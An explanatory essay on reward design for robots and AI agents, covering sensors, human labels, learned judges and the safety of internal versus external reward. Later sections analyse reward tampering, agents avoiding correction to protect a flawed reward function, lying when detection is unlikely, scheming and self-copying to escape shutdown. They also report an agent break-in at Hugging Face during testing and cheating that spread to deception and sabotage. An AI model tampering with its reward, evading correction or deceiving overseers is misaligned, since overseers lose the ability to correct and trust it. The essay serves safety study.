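The simplest replacement for the simulator's reward is an extra sensor. An engineer who wants a robot to open a drawer can put a switch at the back of it. Grasping is also easy to detect, because a gripper that can't close all the way is probably holding something. In TechTalks' *Reinforcement learning for the real world*, the roboticist Sergey Levine describes a 2016 Google project in which 14 robot arms shared their experience as they learned to grasp objects, making more than half a million attempts. Levine says that researchers can't repeat this for every task. The sensor also has to suit the task, since a drawer switch can't detect whether a shirt is folded.

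People can supply the reward for almost anything, including shirts. The company Physical Intelligence relies on them in the system that Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe. Its robots have two arms and three cameras, and learn first from human demonstrations and then from practice. For each practice attempt, the researchers obtain a label for success or failure, and a simple rule turns the label into rewards:

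- −1 for every step before the last
- 0 on the last step if the attempt succeeded
- a large penalty on the last step if it failed

A single label at the end doesn't tell the robot which of its movements were good. The value function fills this in. With these rewards, it estimates minus the number of steps still to go in a successful attempt. Suppose it estimates −500 at one moment and −400 fifty steps later. The robot has used 50 steps to get 100 steps closer to finishing, so those movements were better than expected:

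advantage = (−50) + (−400) − (−500) = +50

The researchers label a movement "positive" if its advantage exceeds a threshold and "negative" otherwise. They also count every correction by a human operator as positive. They train the policy on both kinds of movement, then instruct the robot to produce positive ones when it is working.

Practice more than doubled the number of successful tasks per hour for two of the hardest jobs, making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The success rate was above 90% for every task except the varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours. For T-shirts and shorts, the system learned without human corrections, and after two rounds of 300 attempts each, the robots folded about 50% more items per hour.

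In another experiment, the researchers counted a folded T-shirt as a success only if its collar was centred and faced up. They started each attempt with the shirt laid out in a way that often made the existing policy fail. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot met the stricter standard 97% of the time. People judged the collar by eye when they labelled the attempts, so nobody had to write a formula for its placement.

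Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the system isn't fully autonomous. People still provide the labels, correct mistakes and reset the scene. The robot has a capable policy and value function, but a staff member decides whether a shirt is properly folded.

### Counting the steps that remain

Ghasemipour and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, removed most of this labelling. They started with recordings of people operating robots, and trained a model to predict how many steps remained before the robot reached a given goal. This needs no one to rate anything, since a program can count the frames between any moment in a recording and the moment when the robot reached the goal. During practice, the model's predictions provide the reward:

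reward = predicted steps remaining before the action − predicted steps remaining after it

Suppose a robot is about to push a peg into a socket, and the model predicts that it needs 12 more steps. The robot then drops the peg, and the prediction rises to 45. The reward is 12 − 45 = −33. When the robot picks the peg up again, the prediction falls and the reward is positive. The same predictions are used to detect success, and an attempt ends when the predicted number of steps falls below a small threshold. The researchers found this more reliable than training the model to answer yes or no.

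A frozen copy of the model supplied the rewards, and only the policy learned. This meant the robot couldn't raise its reward by learning to predict fewer steps.

On the real table with blocks, one person looked after three or four robots at a time, stepping in when a block fell off the table or when nobody had shuffled the blocks for five minutes. In about 20 hours, the success rate rose from about 62% to 87%, although practice increased the number of recorded attempts at this type of task by only about 3%. More demonstrations helped far less; before practice, a policy trained on 80% of the recordings was no better than one trained on 20%.

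The model could also judge a task that was missing from its recordings. The researchers replaced the blocks with an artificial banana, which spins if the robot pushes it in the wrong place. In eight hours, two robots improved from about 63% to 85% and learned to push the banana at its middle or its tips. The model had learned from images and text before its robot training, and this earlier learning seems to matter. In the simulated version of the block task, a reward built from a similar model that had started with random weights brought hardly any improvement when the sets of recordings were small.

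The method still has the weakness that CoinRun exposed. Ghasemipour and colleagues show that their reward is the change in a value function that describes how quickly the human operators would have finished. If people always moved the arm out of the way after finishing, the model may predict success whenever the arm moves away. The researchers found that further practice after performance peaks can lower the success rate. They don't know the cause, but suggest the policy may be over-optimising the reward.

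A simulated peg-and-socket task counted as finished only when the peg reached the end of the socket, which none of the cameras could show. The researchers therefore added a small bonus whenever the simulator detected that the peg was fully in. On a real robot, they would have needed a sensor in the socket.

### How accurate are robot judges?

Developers would prefer a general model that can score any robot's performance from a video and the instruction, much as Gemini did for SIMA 2 in video games. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models that can interpret images in this role, using 2,831 videos of 14 types of real robots. Each model scored the result from 1 (no progress) to 5 (perfect), and the researchers compared its score with one that a person had checked.

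Most collections of robot videos show successes, which makes it hard to train or test a judge. The researchers created failures from the same videos by cutting some off before the robot had finished and pairing others with a different instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a success if that was the instruction, a partial success if the instruction was to put the pepper on a shelf, and a failure if it was to clean the pot. When the researchers left these examples out of a small judge's training set, the judge's average error rose from 0.845 to 1.450.

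The table shows how far, on average, each model's score was from the correct one. The right-hand column covers videos in which robots succeeded or failed naturally and people scored the results.

| Model | Average error, whole test | Average error, natural attempts |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.85 | 1.23 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
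| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.61 | 1.44 |

The researchers trained RoboReward 8B themselves for this purpose. For comparison, if all five scores were equally common, guessing at random would give an average error of 1.6, and always answering 3 would give 1.2. The other models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Accuracy varied a lot between sets of videos. GPT-5's average error was 0.28 on one set and 1.37 on another with a different robot. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge with good overall accuracy will work for a particular robot in a particular room.

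A developer also can't tell from an average error how many failures the judge counts as successes, which matters most when the robot is a beginner that seldom succeeds. A judge could score every attempt correctly except near misses, which it gives a 5 instead of a 4. If the five scores are equally common, its average error is 0.2, far better than any model in the table. But a robot that learned from it would get no extra reward for correcting its last small mistake, such as leaving the cup too close to the edge.

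Lee and colleagues also tried the judges on a real robot arm. They trained the arm on two tasks, with at least about 90 attempts for each, and measured how often it succeeded in 20 test attempts.

| Who or what supplied the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (before practice) | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

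On the monkey task, the arm learned a good deal from RoboReward and almost nothing from Gemini, a model Google trained specifically for robotics. With 20 test attempts, that difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 50% and 75% could be. The average error on the benchmark was 0.67 for RoboReward and 0.91 for Gemini, so a modest difference in a judge's accuracy may determine whether a robot learns at all. Simulated experiments on three tasks support this, with a correlation of 0.83 between the judge's accuracy and the trained policy's success.

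In the simulated experiments, policies learned much faster from a judge trained to rate progress than from one trained only to tell success from failure. A five-level scale worked about as well as a continuous one, and people find it easier to apply consistently.

The real robots in these studies learned first from recordings of people operating robots and then practised on the physical task, so they had no simulator reward to lose when they reached the real world. Many walking robots got their early practice in simulation, but developers have found a way to start without it when training robots to fold laundry and make coffee. As a result, those developers had to work out sooner how to evaluate what the robots did.

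### Language-model agents after release

Language models that act as agents, for example by writing software or booking travel, make a similar move. Developers train them in simulated software environments, where an automatic grader runs tests on the code or checks the database for the right booking. The finished agent usually has no grader when a customer uses it.

In most cases, the model's weights don't change during the customer's task, so the missing reward causes no immediate problem. The environment also changes little, because files on the customer's computer work like files in training. But the tasks differ systematically, because developers can train with an automatic grader only on tasks that a program can check, and many of the tasks customers bring can't be checked that way.

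Training a coding agent can create the same ambiguity as always putting the coin at the end of the level. During training, writing a program that works and writing one that passes the tests may earn the same reward nearly every time. But a customer's project may have few tests, or tests that check the wrong thing. On such a project, an agent that has learned to write working programs will look for problems the tests miss, while one that has learned to pass tests will stop as soon as they pass. The two agents can have identical training scores, and the customer gets no later score that would show which one they have.

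CoinRun suggests that it would partly help to include some training tasks where achieving one goal doesn't achieve the other. Developers could mix in projects with missing or faulty tests and have people grade the results. Changing 2% of the levels made a large difference in CoinRun, but there is no reason to expect the same figure to apply to software, because a program can pass its tests and still be bad in many ways, while the coin could differ from the end of the level only in its position.

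If developers want the agent to keep learning from its work for customers, they need a substitute for the grader, and the choices are much the same as for robots. They can record something easy to measure, such as whether the customer kept the code, ask the customer for a rating, or have another model judge the result. Each option measures something slightly different from success. For example, a customer may keep code that contains a hidden fault.

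Software agents have one advantage over robots because developers can copy a customer's project, with permission, and retry the task many times.

### Practising with the sensors the robot will have

A learner in the real world must, in Levine's words, judge its performance "based entirely on realistic sensing without access to privileged information". If its designers want it to keep learning after it leaves the simulator, they can compute the reward in simulation using only what the robot will be able to sense later. For the arm and the cup, this means computing the reward from the simulated camera's images instead of from the coordinates. The robot can then use the same reward function and policy in the kitchen.

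The simulator's exact facts remain useful for checking the judge:

```
reward = judge(camera_images)          # the arm learns from this
on_shelf = distance(cup.position, shelf.target) < 0.03

if reward > 0.5 and not on_shelf:      # the judge passed a failure
    save_for_review(camera_images)
```

If the arm learns to hold the cup in front of the camera, the last two lines detect the error the first time the judge wrongly marks this as a success. The designers can then add these images to the judge's training set with the correct label. In a real kitchen, they would find such a mistake only if someone happened to be watching.

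One drawback of this remedy is that the judge's mistakes slow learning, especially at the beginning. The designers can reduce this problem by using the exact reward at first and switching to the judge once the arm succeeds fairly often.

Using a large model to judge attempts is also slower than comparing coordinates. If the model takes one second per attempt, a single copy needs nearly 12 days to judge a million attempts, whereas a million coordinate comparisons take a moment. The simulator also has to produce realistic images, which a reward based on coordinates doesn't require.

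A judge that works on simulated images may still fail on real ones. Designers can randomise the lighting, colours and camera angles, as they do for the policy, but they should also test the judge on real videos before relying on it. If the sensors can't detect something that matters, as with the peg in the socket, no judge can make up for it, so the designers have to add a sensor or accept a reward that leaves it out.

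Generating its own reward has drawbacks for a robot, and one with a frozen policy gains very little in return. The robot dog on the yoga ball did not need a reward function after training, so its designers had good reason to use whatever the simulator offered.

Levine would rather avoid simulators. He argues that simulation works only for tasks people know how to simulate, and that the tasks where humans most outperform machines are the hardest to simulate. A realistic traffic simulation, for example, needs simulated drivers, which would have to be good automatic drivers themselves. The results with laundry and blocks partly support him, since a few hundred real attempts, or a day of practice, made a clear difference. But those robots already succeeded fairly often when practice began, and failures such as dropping a shirt did no harm. When early failures are dangerous, a simulator is still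 the safest place to find out what behavior a reward function leads to.

The reward could also come from built-in drives instead of a judge of finished tasks. The Aintelope project began trying this with simulated agents in 2022, following Steve Byrnes's account of the brain. Its three founders wanted to find out whether a fairly small set of instincts could produce complex behaviour, shorten training and eventually make agents help one another. By August 2022, they had built a toy world and a simple agent and had collected more than 60 candidate instincts. They had not yet run the experiments that would test their ideas, so this early work provides no evidence that built-in drives keep working when an agent moves to the real world.

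A simple simulation can store how other agents are doing as exact numbers. In the real world, a robot with an instinct to help people would face the same problem as the arm with the cup, because it would have to infer how they are doing from a face, a voice or a request.

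## Is it safer for the reward to come from inside the agent or from outside?

A capable agent has something to tamper with whether its reward comes from inside or outside. If the reward arrives over a radio link or from a button that a person presses, the agent can take over the link or the button. If the agent computes the reward itself, it can rewrite the reward function or feed it false readings. For example, a robot that can move cups can also move the camera used to judge its work, and a software agent that can edit files may be able to edit the file that contains its reward function.

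Whether tampering pays depends on how long it takes and how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose a kitchen robot earns an average of 0.6 per step for putting cups away. It could instead spend two unpaid steps changing the reward program, which would then pay the maximum of 1 at every step, whatever the robot did. At a discount rate of 0.9, the returns are

honest work: 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.9² × 0.6 + … = 0.6 / 0.1 = 6

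tampering: 0 + 0 + 0.9² × 1 + 0.9³ × 1 + … = 0.81 / 0.1 = 8.1

Tampering would still be worth more than honest work if it took four steps (6.6), but not five (5.9), so better locks would protect the reward program from this robot. They help less against a robot that looks further ahead. At a discount rate of 0.99, honest work is worth 60, and tampering is worth slightly more even if it takes 50 steps.

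### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box", a device that sits between the world and an agent's senses. At each step, the agent writes a short program for the box, and the program can replace anything the agent is about to observe. Ring and Orseau worked out how four idealised agents would use the box. These agents plan as well as possible from everything they have observed, which no real computer could do.

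| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | The reward that arrives with its observations | Sets the reward to 1 at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, judged from its observations | Produces the observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of what it will observe | Produces something easy to predict |
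| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about the world | Avoids relying on the box |

The reinforcement learning agent doesn't have to be certain the box exists before it starts using it. If its average reward without the box is r, it will start using the box, at the latest, when it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1/(2 − r). For the kitchen robot, which averages a reward of 0.6 per step, this threshold is about 71%.

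Computing the reward internally isn't enough to make an agent safe. The goal-seeking agent computes its own reward by applying a rule to its observations, and false observations can satisfy that rule.

The knowledge-seeking agent avoids the box because it would learn nothing from the output of a program it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that it is the only one of the four agents that behaves as designed. But a drive to learn, like curiosity, doesn't give an agent a reason to do the task a person wants done, such as tidying a kitchen.

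Ring and Orseau then let the world overwrite the agent's program. A reinforcement learning agent that uses the box already gets the maximum reward at every step, so a change to its program can lower its reward but not raise it. They argue that, under certain conditions, the best such agent behaves exactly like one whose only goal is to preserve its program. A robot that had tampered with its reward would then have a reason to stop people from repairing it. The argument covers a simplified special case, and Ring and Orseau do not present it as a rigorous proof.

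### Judging a plan by the present reward function

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its input. It gives an example of tampering with the reward function that could happen even in a simulator. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run any code by making a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score.

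One remedy goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 was designing programs that could rewrite any part of themselves. The agent predicts what each plan would lead to, then scores the predicted results with the reward function it has now. Leaving out the discount, the difference is one line:

```
# Adds up the rewards the agent would receive
score = sum(reward_function_at_that_time(state) for state in plan)

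# Judges the same future by the present reward function
score = sum(present_reward_function(state) for state in plan)
```

The kitchen robot can predict that once every step gives a reward of 1, it will have no reason to touch another cup. Its current reward function gives nothing for cups left on the counter, so the robot scores the tampering plan at about 0 and doing the task at 6.

An agent that reasons this way may also protect a reward function that is wrong. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants +1 for each diamond and −1 for each rock, but the agent starts with a function that rewards rocks instead. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects the function. The agent can also switch the value of a rock or a diamond between −1 and +1 by stepping on one of two other squares.

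| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximises the reward it will receive | Sets both values to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its present function and foresees how a correction would change its later actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses its present function and assumes it will go on following it | Lets the user correct it and collects diamonds |
| Tries to learn what the user wants | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

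The agent that avoids the user is reasoning correctly. Its present function values rocks, and visiting the user would make it stop collecting them. An agent that assumes it will always follow its present function has no reason to seek out or avoid the user. A kitchen robot that makes this assumption would expect to go back to shelving cups after tampering, so it would score the tampering plan at 0.9² × 6 = 4.86. It would still prefer working without tampering, because tampering wastes two steps.

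Everitt and colleagues leave the choice to the designer, who has to decide whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let people change it. Their results also depend on assumptions that may fail in practice. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. That assumption fails if other people can read the function, and the agent might then change the function to convince them that it will cooperate.

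An agent that tries to learn what the user wants brings other risks. Because it values information about the user's wishes, it might interrogate the user against their will. It may also ignore a correction that it judges uninformative, based on the designer's assumptions about how people give feedback.

### False readings

In another version of the grid, the agent can add fake diamonds to what it sees, as if taping pictures to its camera lens. It gets the most reward by covering its whole view with them and walking to the goal area. Everitt and colleagues also imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to fake its arrival, and stops driving.

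An agent has less reason to block the camera used to compute its reward if it also needs that camera to see. A robot that covers its only lens can no longer see where it is going, but it loses nothing by covering a separate camera used only for the reward. This counts in favour of computing reward from the agent's own sensors. The protection is partial, because an agent may be able to change the reward without altering its other observations, as Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learning agent does.

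In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed a stronger protection, which is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. A robot that has just taped a picture of a cup to its lens can remember doing so and still conclude that the shelf is most likely empty, so its reward stays at 0. However, the beliefs have to be accurate. Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair.

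The reward function must also interpret the beliefs correctly. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that a cup is on the shelf and stores this as the pair (0.9, 0.1). Further training might lead it to store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still read the pair in the old order would reward the agent for leaving the shelf empty. Everitt and colleagues conclude that belief-based reward prevents this kind of tampering only if the function can determine from the agent's beliefs whether the task is done.

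They also point out that an agent with no reason to tamper can still have a badly chosen reward function. Isolating or encrypting the reward program wouldn't fix that either, and they don't expect such defences to hold against increasingly capable agents.

### Does training produce an agent that wants reward?

Tampering was the more valuable plan in the calculation, but a learning agent might never look for it. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward shapes an agent but doesn't usually become its main goal. When reward arrives, the learning algorithm strengthens whatever in the agent's network led to it. This makes certain actions more likely in similar situations, but it doesn't automatically make the agent care about the reward itself.

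Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments, the robot's network is processing rubbish and bins, so training strengthens its tendencies to notice rubbish, pick it up and throw it away. The robot may later work out what the button does and predict that pressing it would make the robot care more about the button and less about rubbish. That would be a bad result by its present values, so it leaves the button alone. The same reasoning protects the agent with Schmidhuber's remedy, but Turner expects it to arise from ordinary training.

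A critic could reply that training selects agents that get a lot of reward, so it should favour agents that seek it. Turner answers that evolution selected animals for leaving descendants but didn't produce animals that care only about having descendants. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects as for seeking reward. Goal misgeneralization in CoinRun has a similar cause, since getting the coin and reaching the end of the level earned the same reward.

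Many algorithms strengthen only actions the agent has tried, so a robot that has never touched its reward program has no experience of tampering to learn from. Turner therefore recommends keeping the button away from the agent until it can understand what pressing it does. The inflated self-grades that Africa and Ting found fit this account, because their models could already write high grades and training strengthened that behavior.

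Turner states some of the limits of his argument himself. In 2023 he added a note that it is about methods that adjust a policy directly, without planning with a model of the world. He also accepts that AIXI, the theoretical agent on which Ring and Orseau based theirs, would seize its reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer gwern disputes the argument more broadly and holds that reward is the target for a wide range of algorithms. An agent that searches imagined futures for the highest predicted reward clearly does aim at reward, if its predictions include the reward it would get by tampering.

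Turner also hadn't analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a trained language model. Such a model has been trained on text about rewards, tests and cheating before it receives its first reward. Unlike the rubbish robot, it may therefore already produce thoughts about the scorer, which training can strengthen.

The effect of reward also depends on whether the agent is still learning. *Two notions of a goal* points out that an agent whose training has ended only chooses actions, while a continual learner, such as a person, acts and learns what to aim for at the same time. An agent could have learned to value a high score during training, but once training ends, it no longer receives rewards that could strengthen a new habit of tampering.

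Finally, an agent may have a reason to tamper even if it doesn't want reward. In a note to Turner's essay, Quintin Pope says that the robot would probably want to control the button anyway, to make sure nobody used it to change the robot's values. Similarly, the agent in the grid avoided the user because it valued rocks.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to have acted largely to understand how the test's scorer worked. Present-day agents can evidently investigate the scorer, at least during a test, but this doesn't establish that they value high scores for their own sake. An agent that simply wanted to complete its assignment might also investigate how the assignment was scored.

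### Rewards from measurements in the world

Much of the dispute over whether reward should come from inside or outside the agent is about who will be able to correct a reward function that turns out to be wrong. David Silver, who worked on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton want the reward to come from measurable results, with users adjusting which results count. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that agents trained in simulators never moved on to real-world problems because simulated problems had precise rewards, while real ones have many rewards that seem ill-defined.

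Language models avoided this by learning from human data and ratings. But an expert who rates a cake recipe without baking it is judging it before anyone knows how the cake will turn out. Silver and Sutton call this "prejudgement" and argue that it limits what an agent can learn, because the agent can't discover a better method that the expert fails to appreciate. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure what happened, such as whether the people who ate the cake found it tasty. They list dozens of other possible signals, including exam results, energy consumption, profit and carbon dioxide levels.

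A single signal wouldn't produce an assistant that does whatever its user asks. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest a neural network that selects and combines signals to suit the user's goal. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might return a reward like this:

reward = a × hours of sleep + b × thousands of steps − c × resting heart rate

The agent learns to increase this reward, while the network uses the user's feedback to adjust a, b and c or to choose other signals. This design falls between the two arrangements because the system can compute its own reward, but its users can still change the rule.

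Silver and Sutton think this could make agents safer in some respects. If an agent started turning the world into paperclips, signs of human concern could change its reward function before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people set goals for one another and revise them when someone exploits a loophole. They also think that slow physical experiments, such as drug trials, may limit how fast AI can improve itself. They acknowledge that agents acting alone for long periods leave people fewer chances to intervene, and that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

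The obvious weakness is that an agent can raise a measurement without improving what the measurement is supposed to track. Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, imagines the fitness agent taking the user's step counter and attaching it to a paint shaker. If b is 1, a user who walks 8,000 steps a day earns the agent 8 points, while a shaker that registers two steps a second all day earns it about 173.

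Silver and Sutton could reply that the user would complain, and the network would then give less weight to steps. Byrnes answers that the complaint is also a measurement, so a sufficiently powerful agent could raise its reward by threatening the user into giving good feedback, or by changing the user so that he showed fewer signs of distress. Adjusting the weights doesn't help if every available combination rewards something dangerous. Byrnes makes the same objection to searching for reward functions automatically.

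Byrnes's examples get more extreme, including an agent that forces its user to exercise forever under threat of death. No fitness app could do this today, and user feedback is probably a good way to improve one. But Silver and Sutton propose their method for agents with superhuman abilities, so it is fair for Byrnes to test it on such agents.

### Penalties for lying and for getting caught

Byrnes objects more broadly to any reward that depends only on visible behaviour or the state of the world. He calls such rewards "behaviorist", and they include almost every reward function that researchers use. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he gives the example of a penalty for lying, which sounds like a good idea but in practice is a penalty for getting caught lying, because a reward function can penalise only the lies it detects.

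Suppose a successful lie gains the agent 1, and a detected one costs it 10 on top of that. If p is the chance of detection, the average reward for a lie is

1 − 10p

Lying earns more reward on average than honesty whenever p is below 10%. An agent that can tell when people are likely to check will learn to be honest when p is high and to lie when it is low. Raising the penalty to 100 lowers the threshold to 1%. As with the crash penalties for self-driving cars, a heavier penalty reduces the number of cases where misbehaving earns more reward, but some remain.

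In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes argues that an agent trained this way would eventually "scheme", acting cooperative while looking for a chance to escape control. It would start with small, deniable violations. Training would reward each one that succeeded, and the agent would gradually learn that breaking rules unnoticed is good in general.

This conclusion doesn't follow from the formula alone. An agent that rarely gets away with a lie in training may develop a general habit of honesty, because the habit is simpler than estimating p each time. Turner's account allows for this, because reward builds habits and the agent need not calculate what each lie would earn. The result therefore depends on what training rewards, and frequent undetected cheating is more dangerous than a rare lapse.

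Anthropic reported in 2025 that when a language model learned to cheat on programming tasks during training, it also began to misbehave in other ways, including deception and sabotage. This supports Byrnes's claim that rewarded cheating can spread beyond the original task, and it fits Turner's claim that reward shapes an agent's dispositions. But language models are trained on many stories in which people who cheat also lie and sabotage, so an agent that learned only from its own experience might generalise differently.

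Byrnes treats today's language models as a separate case. They learn most of their behaviour by imitating human text, and he thinks a model that seems kind can be taken at face value, with some caveats. He worries about future agents that get most of their abilities from reinforcement learning and have no human text or human instincts to make them kind.

### Corrections that an agent can foresee

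Developers usually fix a bad reward by trial and error, as the designers of driving rewards did. Byrnes calls this "the usual agent debugging loop". He thinks it is a great approach for now and expects it to keep working for a while.

He argues that it will fail once agents can plan well enough to anticipate it. Just as someone who thinks the cafeteria may be closed will bring a packed lunch, an agent that expects its programmers to shut it down under certain conditions will plan for that. It could hide its intentions until it had copied itself to computers the programmers didn't control. Unlike a Gran Turismo agent, it would understand that the programmers were watching and what they would do if they disliked what they saw.

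There might be warnings before that point, such as an agent trying to hide something and failing. Byrnes expects developers to respond by training the agent until the warnings stop, which could remove the visible signs and leave the cause in place. Developers could avoid this danger by treating a failed attempt at deception as evidence about the whole training process, instead of correcting only the behaviour they saw.

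An agent rewarded only for short-term results, such as the user's fitness over the next hour, would have less motive to take over the user's life because it would gain little from such a plan. Byrnes accepts that this restriction might help, but it would give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. He also thinks it is too limiting for artificial general intelligence.

A commenter suggests that developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway to build extremely capable agents. If so, they would have useful tools for controlling those agents by the time they needed them. Byrnes replied in 2025 that the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 model was probably a minor training problem that companies would fix very soon. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face suggests that such problems have been harder to remove than he expected, even in systems where he thought the debugging loop still applied.

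### Watching agents in a simulation

Silver is now pursuing his ideas at his own company, Ineffable Intelligence. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, reported in January that Silver had left Google DeepMind to found it. Ravi Mhatre of Lightspeed, a venture capital firm that backs the company, says Silver has argued throughout his career for scaling intelligence "without human priors".

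In the WIRED interview *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver says developing such agents inside simulations will help with safety because researchers will be able to see how an agent treats others, including less intelligent ones.

A simulation would let researchers repeat the same situation thousands of times with small changes. But they would still only be observing behaviour, and selfish agents can also behave well. Jacob Cannell's plan to select for kindness in a sealed world has the same problem, though he would keep his agents unaware of the test. An agent that knew it was in a simulation could behave well until it left.

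Someone also has to decide what the simulated agents get rewarded for. If their reward depends on cooperating with weaker agents, they may learn to treat those agents well only while cooperation brings reward.

### Values that hold when nobody is watching

The best argument for external reward is that people can correct it. A developer who notices that the kitchen robot leaves cups too close to the edge can change one program and retrain every copy of the robot, without having to persuade the robot or even know how it represents a shelf. But external reward reflects only what its sensors and judges can detect. People also have to protect the channel that delivers it, and the agent may become better at attacking that channel than they are at defending it.

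One argument for internal values is that they can still work when nobody is checking. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being that offers him a series of secret bargains. In one, pressing a button would destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens and get his spouse a small bubble tea. He wouldn't press it, even though nobody would ever find out. But he expects an agent trained on visible behaviour to learn to accept such offers, because breaking rules unnoticed has earned it reward.

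Byrnes attributes the difference to rewards that depend on what a person is thinking. Someone who realises an hour later that a confusing remark was a compliment gets a reward at that moment, although nothing outside has changed. People can also get a faint version of others' approval by imagining how others see them, which Byrnes considers the basis of pride. He thinks the brain's Steering Subsystem produces these rewards by reading some of the activity in the rest of the brain. A machine could work similarly if its reward function took readings from the agent's own network as well as from cameras and trackers.

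Such a reward could penalise an intention to lie before anyone detected a lie. But the reward function would need an accurate detector of lying intentions, and the agent might learn to plan lies in a form the detector didn't recognise, much as it could fool a camera by holding the cup in front of it. Byrnes says he has no good plan for building a reward function that would make a powerful agent care about people, and claims that nobody else has one either, though he thinks one probably exists.

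Internal values also become harder to change once an agent acts to protect them. Many people avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicts, although their reward function would rate taking it as good. Some people with an addiction take medicines such as naltrexone. Byrnes describes this as essentially editing their reward function to agree with their learned values. This seems admirable in a person looking after their own life, but a programmer would be much less pleased to find that an agent had edited its reward function because it disagreed with the programmer about what was good.

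A designer could respond by stopping the agent's values from changing partway through training, before it learns to exploit every error in the reward function. Byrnes thinks that stopping all such changes after a set time is too crude, though limiting certain kinds of change might work better. The agent's values would then depend heavily on its experiences before that point, and it would still have to apply those values to new situations.

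The two arrangements can also be combined. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that learns what its user wants but plans as if the learning process will never change. Such an agent has no reason to stop people from replacing that process. If it starts to misinterpret the user, people can freeze its reward function and then edit it directly.

Byrnes sketches a different combination, in which an agent values being correctable. The agent scores each plan on how well it fits two concepts, "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control", and combines the scores. Suppose seizing a factory scores 1.0 for paperclips and 0 for control, while asking for a larger budget scores 0.5 and 0.9. With equal weights, the plans average 0.5 and 0.7, so the agent asks for the larger budget.

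However, the agent seizes the factory if human control has a weight below about 36%. The designers also have to train the agent's concept of human control accurately enough that a plan can't satisfy the concept while taking control away from humans. Human control has to count throughout the plan, because if only the final outcome counted, the agent could take over now and hand control back later.
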